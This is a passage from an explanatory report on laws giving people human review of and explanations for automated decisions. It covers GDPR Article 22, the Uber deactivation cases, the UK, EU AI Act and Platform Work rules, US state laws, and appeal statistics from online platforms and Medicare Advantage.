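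Suppose a customer of the clothes chain asks Ellie for a human and reaches Priya after eight minutes. Priya can see that the customer's $120 coat never arrived, but her software only lets her approve refunds up to $50. AB 1609 limits the time customers spend in "escalation queues", but it doesn't require the chain to give Priya more authority or pass the case to someone who has it.

Companies have some good reasons for these limits. If every agent could approve any refund, fraudsters would only need to persuade one of them. A lawmaker could allow for this by requiring agents to pass disputed refusals to someone with authority, who must answer by a deadline. Brinsa (2026) makes a similar point about New York City's proposal in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, arguing that a refund needs someone who can approve it.

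California has protected human authority more directly in medicine. *AB 1979* (GovBuddy, 2026), signed two days after AB 1609, requires health providers to take reasonable steps to ensure that licensed professionals can still exercise independent judgement when AI informs a patient's care. A doctor who disagrees with the software should therefore be free to act on that view, but Priya has no equivalent protection if she disagrees with Ellie.

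## The right to have an automated decision reviewed by a person

The supervisor in the Apple dispute apparently agreed with the customer but could not change the outcome. A right to human review is meant to address this problem by making someone reconsider the decision itself. The most influential version is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 covers any automated system that uses personal data to make certain decisions, whether or not the system counts as AI.

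### What Article 22 covers

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

The EU's Court of Justice reads "decision" broadly. It can include calculating someone's credit score, even if another company then decides whether to lend.

The EU's data protection authorities explain in their guidelines that a company can't escape Article 22's rules on full automation by having an employee routinely apply whatever the software recommends. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

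A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a state benefit. The GDPR's preamble gives two examples of serious effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention.

Article 22 probably does not cover an ordinary refund dispute. If Ellie, the clothes shop's support bot, refuses to refund a $120 coat and no employee looks at the claim, the decision is fully automated, but losing $120 rarely changes a person's circumstances much. The customer could argue that the refusal had a legal effect because they were legally owed the refund. Article 22 sets no minimum sum, so the answer may depend on the court. The right is much more useful to people who have lost a loan, a job or an account they earn a living from.

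### When a company may automate anyway

The Court of Justice treats Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects. There are three exceptions. A company may use a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

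A company that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Suppose a bank's software refuses Maria a loan because its records show her as unemployed. She can state her view by telling the bank that she started a job last month. She can ask for human intervention, so that an employee who can check her payslip looks at her case. She can also contest the decision, and the bank then has to deal with her claim that the refusal was wrong. The bank normally has a month to respond and can take two more if the request is complex. It doesn't have to lend her the money if a proper review reaches the same result.

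Maria gets this review only if she asks for it after the software has refused her, so the person who has to start the process is the one with the least information about how the decision was made.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided in December 2023, a woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about the score behind the refusal. SCHUFA gave her only general information and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

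The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

The Court was worried about a gap in protection if only the bank were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

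The ruling also limits what a company can achieve by having a person make the final decision. If a loan officer signs every refusal but nearly always follows the score, the score can still count as the decision. The Court didn't say how often a lender must follow a score before it is drawing strongly on it. A lender that followed it in 99 of 100 cases would almost certainly meet that test, while one that followed it in 70 could more plausibly argue that it didn't. It is also less clear how the ruling applies when the same company produces the score and employs the person who follows it.

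Regulators have since applied Article 22 to other credit checks. The trade publication PPC Land reports that in August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

### What a company has to explain

The GDPR also requires companies to tell people that they use automated decisions of this kind and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated assessment suggested she might not pay.

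The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach her result. The agency had to explain them concisely and in a way she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a technical description of every step would be enough.

According to the Court, one useful approach is to show how different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might say that the customer would have passed if she had lived at her address for two years instead of six months. She could then check whether the agency had the right move-in date, and would know what evidence to send if it did not.

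A company can't refuse to explain a decision just by calling its method a trade secret. If it believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. This protects the right in law, but a customer may need to bring a case to have those interests weighed. Even after these rulings, a German administrative court had to order SCHUFA in November 2025 to explain individual score calculations, according to PPC Land.

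### Whether the EU has changed Article 22

As of late October 2026, the EU was negotiating changes to Article 22 but had not adopted any. The European Commission proposed changes in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. These proposals are separate from the AI Act amendments that the EU adopted in the summer of 2026.

The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The conditions would have been close to the existing exceptions, so the rewording alone might have made little difference, but a prohibition makes it clearer that the company must justify automation.

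The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, moved back towards the existing structure. Its April paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its exceptions but would make the contract exception easier to use, because a company would not have to show that only a machine could make the decision. A bank might therefore be allowed to automate loan decisions even if it could have staff make them.

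The Council agreed its negotiating position in October, but Parliament had not yet agreed its own, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. An earlier draft from Parliament largely kept the safeguards for automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

### Uber's automated deactivations

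In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for letting software deactivate drivers' accounts and failing to tell drivers properly about it. The case covers 2018 to 2022. It began when more than 170 drivers complained through a French human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. France's regulator, the CNIL, received the complaint in 2020, but the Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

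CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) gives an official summary of the Dutch authority's findings. Software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected signs of possible fraud. It also deactivated accounts because of low customer ratings, sometimes temporarily and sometimes permanently. The authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

The case fits Article 22 closely. Shutting off an account is a decision, and the authority found that no person was involved in making it. The effect is serious because a driver whose account is blocked can't accept rides or earn money through Uber.

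Uber disputes the decision. It told Reuters that its policies included human reviews and let drivers challenge suspensions (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and never became permanent without human review.

That last statement doesn't contradict the regulator, whose finding on fraud concerns only temporary deactivations. But Uber and the regulator disagree about drivers with low ratings. The regulator found that software sometimes removed them permanently, while Uber says it never automated permanent deactivations.

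Uber also calls the fine disproportionate and says it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. This figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, so it doesn't show how many drivers lost income through temporary suspensions over the whole period. The authority has not published a total either.

The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, which PPC Land puts at €44.5 billion. The legal maximum is 4%, or about €1.78 billion. The regulator says Uber has since stopped the conduct.

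PPC Land reports that Uber has appealed the fine. It may be reduced or annulled. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by May 2026. Uber is also still contesting two earlier fines that arose from the same French complaint.

Even if Uber loses, the fine will not compensate the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them seek their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation. More than six years after the complaint, the case has been of little practical help to a driver who wanted an employee to check a suspension the week it happened.

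### How missing information blocks a challenge

The Dutch authority's finding about information matters because a driver who lacks information may be unable to use the other rights. According to Sterling, Uber used software to look for drivers who took unnecessary detours to raise the fare or accepted trips without intending to complete them.

Suppose the software suspends a driver named Samir for taking a long route to the airport on 4 March, which he took because the police had closed the main road. If he receives only a message that his account shows signs of fraud, he faces three obstacles.

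The driver doesn't know that software made the decision, so he has no reason to invoke Article 22. He doesn't know that the problem was a detour, so he can only make a general denial. Without the trip record, he can't connect the accusation to the road closure. An employee who reviews his appeal sees only a fraud warning and his statement that he did nothing wrong.

With the explanation that the Court of Justice required in the Dun & Bradstreet case, Samir could learn that the airport trip caused the suspension and that a shorter route would have prevented it. He could then send evidence that the road was closed, and the reviewer could assess it.

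The regulator had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023, partly for making it unnecessarily complicated for drivers to see their own data, according to Digital Watch's *Dutch DPA fines Uber €10 million for privacy violations*. The French drivers needed an outside organisation's help to request data before their complaint led to an investigation. A suspended driver acting alone would probably have given up much earlier.

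An identity disclosure would not remove these obstacles. Article 50 of the AI Act would require a support bot to tell Samir that it was an AI, but not that different software had suspended him or why.

### When human involvement is only symbolic

The central finding in the regulator's case against Uber was that no human took part in the decisions. Courts in Amsterdam had already considered the harder question of what happens when a company can identify employees who did.

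In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had accused six drivers who worked in Britain of fraud or similar misconduct and deactivated their accounts, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers wanted information about the decisions. In the case against Ola, drivers also asked about a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how the company allocated rides.

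Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. The court found that these reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. The decisions therefore counted as solely automated, and the drivers were entitled to information about them.

Another WageIndicator summary describes a ruling that every deactivation involved meaningful human intervention. The summary may describe the earlier stage of the case, because the lower court reached a similar conclusion, which Fountain Court Chambers says the appeal court overturned.

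Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also held that Uber couldn't use trade secrecy to withhold information needed to explain its decisions. This meant drivers could test Uber's account of what had happened. But it took them two rounds of litigation to establish that the right applied, and they had to go back to court in October 2023, saying Uber had not complied.

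The Amsterdam rulings are important because they were based on what employees did instead of whether the company employed them. But they are decisions about particular facts, so they don't establish how many minutes another company's reviews must take or how often its staff must disagree with the software. The Dutch regulator has tried to set a more general standard. Its 2025 draft guidance, as described by PPC Land, requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to use that authority when necessary.

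### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. The new articles have been fully in force since 5 February 2026 and do not apply retroactively.

Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK has moved from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" for most decisions. A British ride-hailing company can now let software deactivate a driver without first showing that the contract requires it or that the driver has consented, though it still needs a lawful reason to use the driver's data. Restrictions close to the old rule remain for sensitive data.

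In the UK, a company that automates a significant decision must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards closely resemble those in the EU's Article 22, but they now provide most of the protection in the UK because the law no longer stops companies from automating such decisions.

The UK law defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement". It doesn't define "meaningful", though anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using data to evaluate or predict things about a person. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying what counts. They could say that quick approvals don't count, or that a fairly light check is enough.

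According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, British employers now have two ways to comply. They can accept that software makes the decision and provide the safeguards, or they can redesign the process so that a person is meaningfully involved. Either may work well for a job applicant. But if the employer chooses the second option and the person's involvement is superficial, the applicant doesn't get a proper decision, and gets a review only if they challenge the employer.

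The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, refers to "inconsistent implementation of meaningful human involvement". The assessment accompanied new draft guidance, which excludes systems that only apply rules already set by a person. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance* gives the example of a system that accepts or declines payment cards by type.

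That exclusion could cause disputes. A ride-hailing company might argue that a minimum customer rating is just a rule its managers set. Drivers could reply that a customer rating, unlike the type of a payment card, is an evaluation of their work.

Under the same act, police and other law enforcement bodies can withhold the usual safeguards for certain reasons, such as avoiding harm to an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable. This review is unusual because the person affected doesn't have to ask for it, or even know that there was a decision.

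### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act regulates certain systems before they make or influence decisions. Its main human oversight duties cover high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, managing workers and assessing people's credit.

Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

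Article 26(11) requires deployers of high-risk systems that make decisions about people, or help to make them, to tell those people that they are using the system. This includes AI that people don't interact with directly, which Article 50(1) doesn't cover. For example, a bank that used AI to assess a loan application would have to tell the applicant, even if the applicant only ever spoke to an employee.

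Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect, and the person must believe that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer then has to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The deployer doesn't have to reconsider the decision, so an applicant who was unfairly refused could still need another law to overturn the refusal after receiving an explanation.

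Articles 14 and 26 don't yet apply. The EU's 2026 amendments moved the start date for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. This delay includes the Article 26(11) notice. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* describes a fixed start date for that notice. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, the start date is 2 August 2028.

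It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. It is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying those systems are also postponed. Anyone who relies on Article 86 before December 2027 is therefore likely to face a dispute over whether it applies.

### Stronger rights for platform workers

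The EU's Platform Work Directive gives platform workers such as the Uber drivers more specific protection. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

Under the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. The directive has no general exception for contracts or consent. A platform could still use software to flag suspected fraud, but an employee would have to decide whether to suspend a driver.

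Platforms must also tell workers about the automated systems they use, and give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect. Workers can discuss a decision with a contact person and ask for a review. The platform must give a precise, properly supported written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, offer adequate compensation.

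These explanation and review rights cover decisions "taken or supported" by an automated system. Samir could therefore ask for a review even if an employee had approved his suspension, without first having to prove that the approval was symbolic. He would also have the reasons for the decision when he wrote his appeal.

Even when a person has to make the initial decision, a rushed employee could approve every suspension the software suggests. The directive tries to reduce this risk by requiring enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the system. It also protects them from dismissal or other punishment for overriding it.

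### California and Colorado

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but California and Colorado have adopted rules for important decisions.

California's privacy regulator finalised its rules on automated decision-making technology in September 2025. Businesses already using the technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027. Significant decisions include those about lending, housing, education, health care and work (such as suspending or dismissing independent contractors), but would not include whether to refund a coat.

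A business must notify people before it uses the technology and must usually let them opt out. It can refuse an opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who has the authority to overturn the decision. Other exceptions cover some hiring and work-allocation systems. People can also ask how the technology reached a decision about them.

These rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. California is more precise than the EU or the UK about what human involvement exempts a decision. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who only clicks "approve" would fail this test, but a customer would have trouble finding out that the employee did nothing more.

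California legislators have also tried to regulate discipline and dismissal directly. Under SB 7, which Governor Newsom vetoed in October 2025, employers could not have relied solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they relied primarily on one, a human reviewer would have had to gather and consider other relevant information. This duty matters because a reviewer who sees only the software's conclusion has little basis for disagreeing with it. SB 947, introduced in 2026, returned to the issue.

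Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, starts on 1 January 2027 and covers technology that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. Businesses must give people notice and, after an adverse outcome, an explanation. People can correct wrong data and ask for meaningful human review, but a business only has to provide that review as far as is commercially reasonable. A company could argue that reviewing thousands of low-value decisions would cost too much.

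### The laws compared

| Law | What triggers it | What people are told | Who has to act | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | That automation is in use, its logic and its likely consequences | The company must have an exception. The person must then ask for a review. | Reconsider the case, with authority to change the result |
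| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision | The person must ask | Intervene and allow a challenge, with no detailed standard in the act |
| EU AI Act | Use of a high-risk system to make or support a decision | That the system is in use | The company must arrange oversight. The person must ask for an explanation. | Be able to override the system, but not reopen a case on request |
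| Platform Work Directive | A decision that an automated system makes or supports | The systems in use, and written reasons for serious decisions | The platform must have a human decide suspensions. The worker must ask for a later review. | Give a reasoned reply within two weeks and correct violations |
| California's privacy rules | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces a human in a significant decision | That the business plans to use it, and how it works | The person must opt out or appeal | Analyse the case, with authority to overturn the result |
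| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences an important decision | That it is in use, and an explanation after an adverse outcome | The person must ask | Carry out a meaningful review, as far as commercially reasonable |

### How a nominal human removes the right

*Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide for London's public bodies by LOTI and Shoosmiths, explains that human involvement has two functions in these laws. It determines whether a decision is solely automated, and organisations must also provide it to comply. An organisation can therefore use a weak human check before the decision to avoid offering a stronger one afterwards.

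Suppose a ride-hailing platform's software flags 1,000 drivers a month. If the software suspends them by itself, Article 22 applies. If 200 of them ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the platform needs 100 hours of staff time. It could instead have an employee click "confirm" on all 1,000 suspensions, which would take less than three hours at ten seconds each. The platform could then tell the drivers that a person had made every decision.

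The second process is worse for drivers, and after the Amsterdam rulings it shouldn't work legally. But it can work in practice, because the platform is the first to decide whether its own process is solely automated, and the driver sees only the result. The GDPR requires companies to be able to demonstrate compliance, which helps drivers once a regulator or court gets involved. Until then, the company can tell a driver who asks for a review that Article 22 doesn't apply.

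Under the British law covering the intelligence services, a decision no longer counts as entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". This applies even if the person never looks at the decision.

The gap is widest where the right depends on the decision being fully automated, as under the GDPR, UK law and California's rules. Strict definitions of human involvement narrow the gap, but people still have to find out what the employee did. The Platform Work Directive and Colorado's law avoid much of the problem by covering decisions that software supports or materially influences. The AI Act's right to an explanation also applies when a person makes the final decision based on the AI's output.

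A right to review every decision that software had influenced could overwhelm staff and slow down urgent cases, because almost every large organisation uses software to sort, score or summarise cases. Limiting the right to serious decisions reduces that burden. Colorado's requirement that the influence be material also reduces it, but gives companies another point to dispute, which is whether the influence was material.

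Lawmakers could also keep the narrower trigger but make the company prove that the trigger had not been met. When a driver challenged a suspension, the platform would have to show who had reviewed it, what evidence they had seen, how long they had taken and whether they could have refused the suspension. If it couldn't, the decision would count as automated. Records of review times and of how often reviewers disagreed with the system would make it hard to present a ten-second, one-click approval as a human decision, though they would not prove that an employee had thought carefully about a case.

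## How many people ask for a review and what they gain

A right to review corrects a wrong decision only if the person affected uses it and the review works. The share of wrong decisions that get corrected is therefore a product of four smaller shares:

*corrected = know × ask × get through × win*

"Know" is the share of wrongly refused people who know that a machine was involved, and "ask" is the share of that group who request a review. "Get through" is the share of requests that reach a reviewer, and "win" is the share of reviewed refusals that the reviewer reverses.

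In an invented example, software wrongly refuses 1,000 people. Of these, 600 know about the software, and 10% of those 600 ask for a review. Reviewers see 80% of the requests and reverse 70% of the refusals they review.

| | Know | Ask | Get through | Win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 600 | 60 | 48 | about 34 |
| Everyone knows about the software | 1,000 | 100 | 80 | 56 |
| The asking rate triples to 30% | 600 | 180 | 144 | about 101 |
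| Both changes | 1,000 | 300 | 240 | 168 |

Telling everyone about the software helps 22 more people, which is the most it can do because most people already knew about it. There is much more room to raise the share of people who ask for a review. If 540 of the 600 people who knew about the software never asked, even a process that reviewed and corrected every case brought to it would help only 60.

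The example assumes that people who don't know about the software never ask. That is reasonable for a right like Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies only to automated decisions. But many appeal systems are open to anyone who gets a bad decision. If 5% of the 400 people who didn't know asked anyway, about 11 of them would win, and telling everyone would add 11 corrections instead of 22.

### Complaints to online platforms

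The largest set of real figures comes from the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. A platform that removes a post must give the user a statement of reasons, including whether it used automation. The user can then complain to the platform for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automation alone.

Users appealed 165 million decisions in the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Maynard's blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which compiles the platforms' official filings, lists 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025. Platforms reversed 39.1% of these overall, but the rate was 9.6% at YouTube, 46.2% at TikTok and 93.5% at the online shop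 SHEIN. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but didn't report how many succeeded.

Measuring how often people ask for a review also requires the number of decisions they could have challenged. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives both figures for the EU. In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items, 81% of them automatically. It received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,034 items. Users challenged roughly 9% of removals, and about 35% of those complaints succeeded, which reversed about 3.3% of all removals. These shares are approximate because some complaints concerned removals from an earlier period.

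Users challenged 23% of removals for bullying and harassment, most of which involved a human, but fewer than 4% of removals for spam, nearly all of which were automatic. Spammers have little reason to argue about a deleted post, while someone accused of bullying may care a great deal, so the gap doesn't show that people are less willing to challenge a machine.

It is also unclear how many users learn that a machine was involved. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares platforms' reports with the 630 million statements of reasons that eight platforms sent to a public EU database in the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but classed none of their statements as fully automated. X classed almost all of its statements as involving no automation, which Trujillo and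 colleagues consider implausible because X usually acted on the day the content appeared. The database doesn't contain the messages that users read, so some users may have received better information.

### Disputes outside the platform

Users who lose a complaint can go to an independent dispute body, but very few do. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided. These bodies ruled against the platform in 85.5% of the cases they decided.

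That figure probably exaggerates how often the bodies found a mistake, because a platform can lose without anyone examining the content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers one body's work from April 2025 to March 2026. In 72% of its roughly 10,300 decisions, the centre decided for the user by default because the platform hadn't supplied the content. When it could review the content, it overturned 59% of the platforms' decisions. That 59% includes many complaints about harmful posts that a platform had left up. For posts that a platform had removed, the centre overturned 52% of decisions.

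Most of the centre's eligible disputes about account suspensions failed at the "get through" step. It received more than 5,000 but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. It overturned about a third of those suspensions, so users won after an actual review in only about 1% of eligible disputes.

Winning by default doesn't necessarily help users, because the centre's rulings aren't binding. Decisions took an average of 65 days, and a user who wins can still be left without an account. Platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its rulings.

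### Denied care in Medicare Advantage

Similar counts exist for US health insurance, where the decisions have much higher stakes. Medicare Advantage plans are private plans within Medicare, the public programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it.

Some insurers use AI to review these requests, but many of the decisions did not involve AI, and the figures don't separate those from the ones that did. So the figures are evidence of how people use a right to appeal, but not of how they respond to AI.

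*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers denied 4.1 million requests in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials and left the other 3.6 million unchallenged. Insurers at least partly overturned 80.7% of the appealed denials, which is about 380,000, or 9% of all denials.

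KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports the latest reversal rate, 67% for 2025. This doesn't show that the rate fell, because the new figure covers only non-urgent requests to the six largest insurers. Insurers also didn't have to publish the number of appeals, so we can't tell from the new data whether more people are appealing.

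The 2025 reversal rates were lower for private plans in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes (47%), and for plans sold through the federal insurance marketplace (43%). One possible reason is that a Medicare Advantage insurer that upholds a denial must automatically send the case to an independent reviewer. Federal inspectors have suggested that this encourages insurers to review denials more closely at the first level of appeal, and so to overturn more of them. Automatic referral also means that a patient who is too ill or tired to make a second request still gets an independent review.

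### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

The people who appeal aren't a random sample of those who were refused, so we can't conclude from the 80.7% figure that insurers get four in five denials wrong.

We can't tell from appeals alone how many refusals were wrong. Suppose people appeal 100 of 1,000 refusals and win 80. The error rate is 8% if all 900 unchallenged refusals were correct, and 98% if they were all wrong.

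People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the error rate among all denials. Some of KFF's figures for traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, fit this explanation. In 2022, people appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals. For non-emergency ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of those appeals. But the pattern doesn't always hold. Among the large Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024, Kaiser had both the lowest appeal rate (1.6%) and the lowest reversal rate (51%).

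Successful appeals can still establish a minimum number of errors. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a theoretical paper by researchers at Meta, express this as

*F* ≥ (1 − *ε*)*R*

where *F* is the number of wrongful removals, *R* is the number of reversals after appeal, and *ε* is the share of reversals that didn't correct a real mistake. In their example, a platform removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of the removals. If every reversal corrected a mistake, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. A platform that had promised an error rate of no more than 3% would have broken its promise, unless over 36% of its reversals were for some other reason.

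This minimum holds no matter who appeals. If people with good cases don't appeal, the true number of errors is further above it, so a low count of successful appeals can't show that a system is accurate.

The same reasoning suggests that at least 3.3% of Facebook's removals and 9% of Medicare Advantage denials were wrong, but neither figure is a strict minimum. The method only works if each reversed decision is in the group being counted, but some of the posts Facebook restored had been removed in an earlier period. Insurers also overturn some denials because a doctor has sent a missing document, and those denials may have been correct on the evidence available at the time. Meta similarly warns about its own data that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored".

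### Who asks and who stays silent

About one in ten people challenged the decision in both the Facebook and Medicare Advantage figures, even though a refused treatment usually matters much more than a deleted post. Appealing a refused treatment can also take far more work.

*Designing for Contestation* (2021) summarises Sarah Myers West's survey of social media users who had content taken down by platforms, including 230 who had appealed and 245 who had not. Some of those who hadn't appealed didn't know how to, while others didn't expect a response. Some who did appeal said the platform had told them they could but hadn't explained how. A notice that AI had made the decision wouldn't have shown people how to appeal or led them to expect a response.

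Research on American health insurance claims found no link between patients' education and whether they contested a denial, according to Medical Economics (2025). About 40% of the denials came from billing errors or processing mistakes, which patients may be able to fix without knowing how the insurer's software works.

The same research found that patients from racial minorities were less likely to contest a denial but more likely to succeed when they did. One explanation is that they challenged only the most obvious mistakes. If so, their higher success rate would be a sign of a problem, because patients with valid but less obvious claims were not contesting their denials.

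Periop Leader (2025) reports that a successful challenge saved patients $136 on average. Someone who expects several hours of phone calls and even odds of winning might reasonably decide that the potential savings aren't worth the effort.

Under the DSA, platforms can also temporarily stop handling complaints from users who repeatedly make clearly unfounded ones. Maynard counts about 1.65 million such suspensions in six months, 92% of them at YouTube. The rule protects reviewers from abuse, but a user who has lost several complaints may become reluctant to make another, even a justified one.

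Some complaint systems make it hard to present a good case. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process doesn't let EU users explain their disagreement or provide supporting evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law. If the finding is right, a user could get a review but have no way to give the reviewer a fact that would change the result.

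Much less is public about requests under Article 22 of the GDPR. The DSA requires platforms to publish complaint figures, but the GDPR doesn't require companies to report how many people ask for a human review or how many succeed. An employer that uses software to reject thousands of applicants can keep those figures private. The complaint by more than 170 Uber drivers shows that people do challenge automated decisions, but not how many of the drivers Uber deactivated had asked the company for a review.

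### What gets more people to ask

In the closest experiment, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial companies, tested seven versions of a letter telling customers that they could claim compensation companies owed them. The Decision Lab's *Nudges to claim redress* reports that setting out the information in bullet points and sending reminders worked best. Changing the envelope or adding a logo made little difference, and a chief executive's signature reduced responses.

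These results suggest that a refusal letter should state the reason and the way to appeal in a few short lines, and that the organisation should send a reminder before the deadline. But claiming money that a company has already offered is easier than challenging a refusal, because the customer doesn't have to argue that anyone made a mistake or find evidence of one.

A one-step request might lead more people to ask for a review than a clearer letter would, because it reduces the work of asking instead of just explaining it. For example, the bank that refused Maria a loan could put a button beside the reason for the refusal so that she could upload a new payslip and send her case to an employee. Help from someone who knows the system could have a similar effect. In Medicare Advantage, a doctor can appeal for a patient and may already have the missing record. These are reasonable inferences,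 but the compensation experiment didn't test them.

Making reviews easier to request would also attract more people with weak cases. If Facebook's complaint rate tripled, the company would have to handle about 4.5 million more complaints in six months. The change would have worked for users if more mistakes were corrected, even though the reversal rate would probably fall and a company might cite that as proof that the extra complaints were pointless. A company would have to weigh that gain against longer waits for everyone and the cost of the extra reviews.

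### Whether an unused right still seems fair

Since most people never appeal, a right to review might matter mainly because it makes them feel fairly treated. Psychologists have long found that people value having a say even when it doesn't change the result. In a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, students who could give their opinion about a work target considered the process fairer than those who had no say. This was true even when they spoke after the decision, although speaking beforehand had a larger effect.

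Those students actually spoke, so the experiment doesn't show how people feel about an appeal they never make. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) applies this kind of research to hiring and predicts that applicants will value an appeal more if a human already takes part in the decision, because a person with authority can act on what they say. It also predicts that they will value an independent audit for bias less than an appeal, because an audit doesn't reopen their case.

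If an unused right to appeal makes people feel better, that isn't necessarily good for them. Someone wrongly refused may accept the decision more readily because they could appeal, and so never do it. The organisation would then look fairer while correcting fewer mistakes. A useful test would measure both how fair people think the process is and how many people with valid cases appeal.

### The missing experiment

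No published study seems to isolate how disclosing the use of AI affects whether people ask for a review. This is the central gap in the evidence, because disclosure can help people get a decision corrected only if it leads more of them to challenge it.

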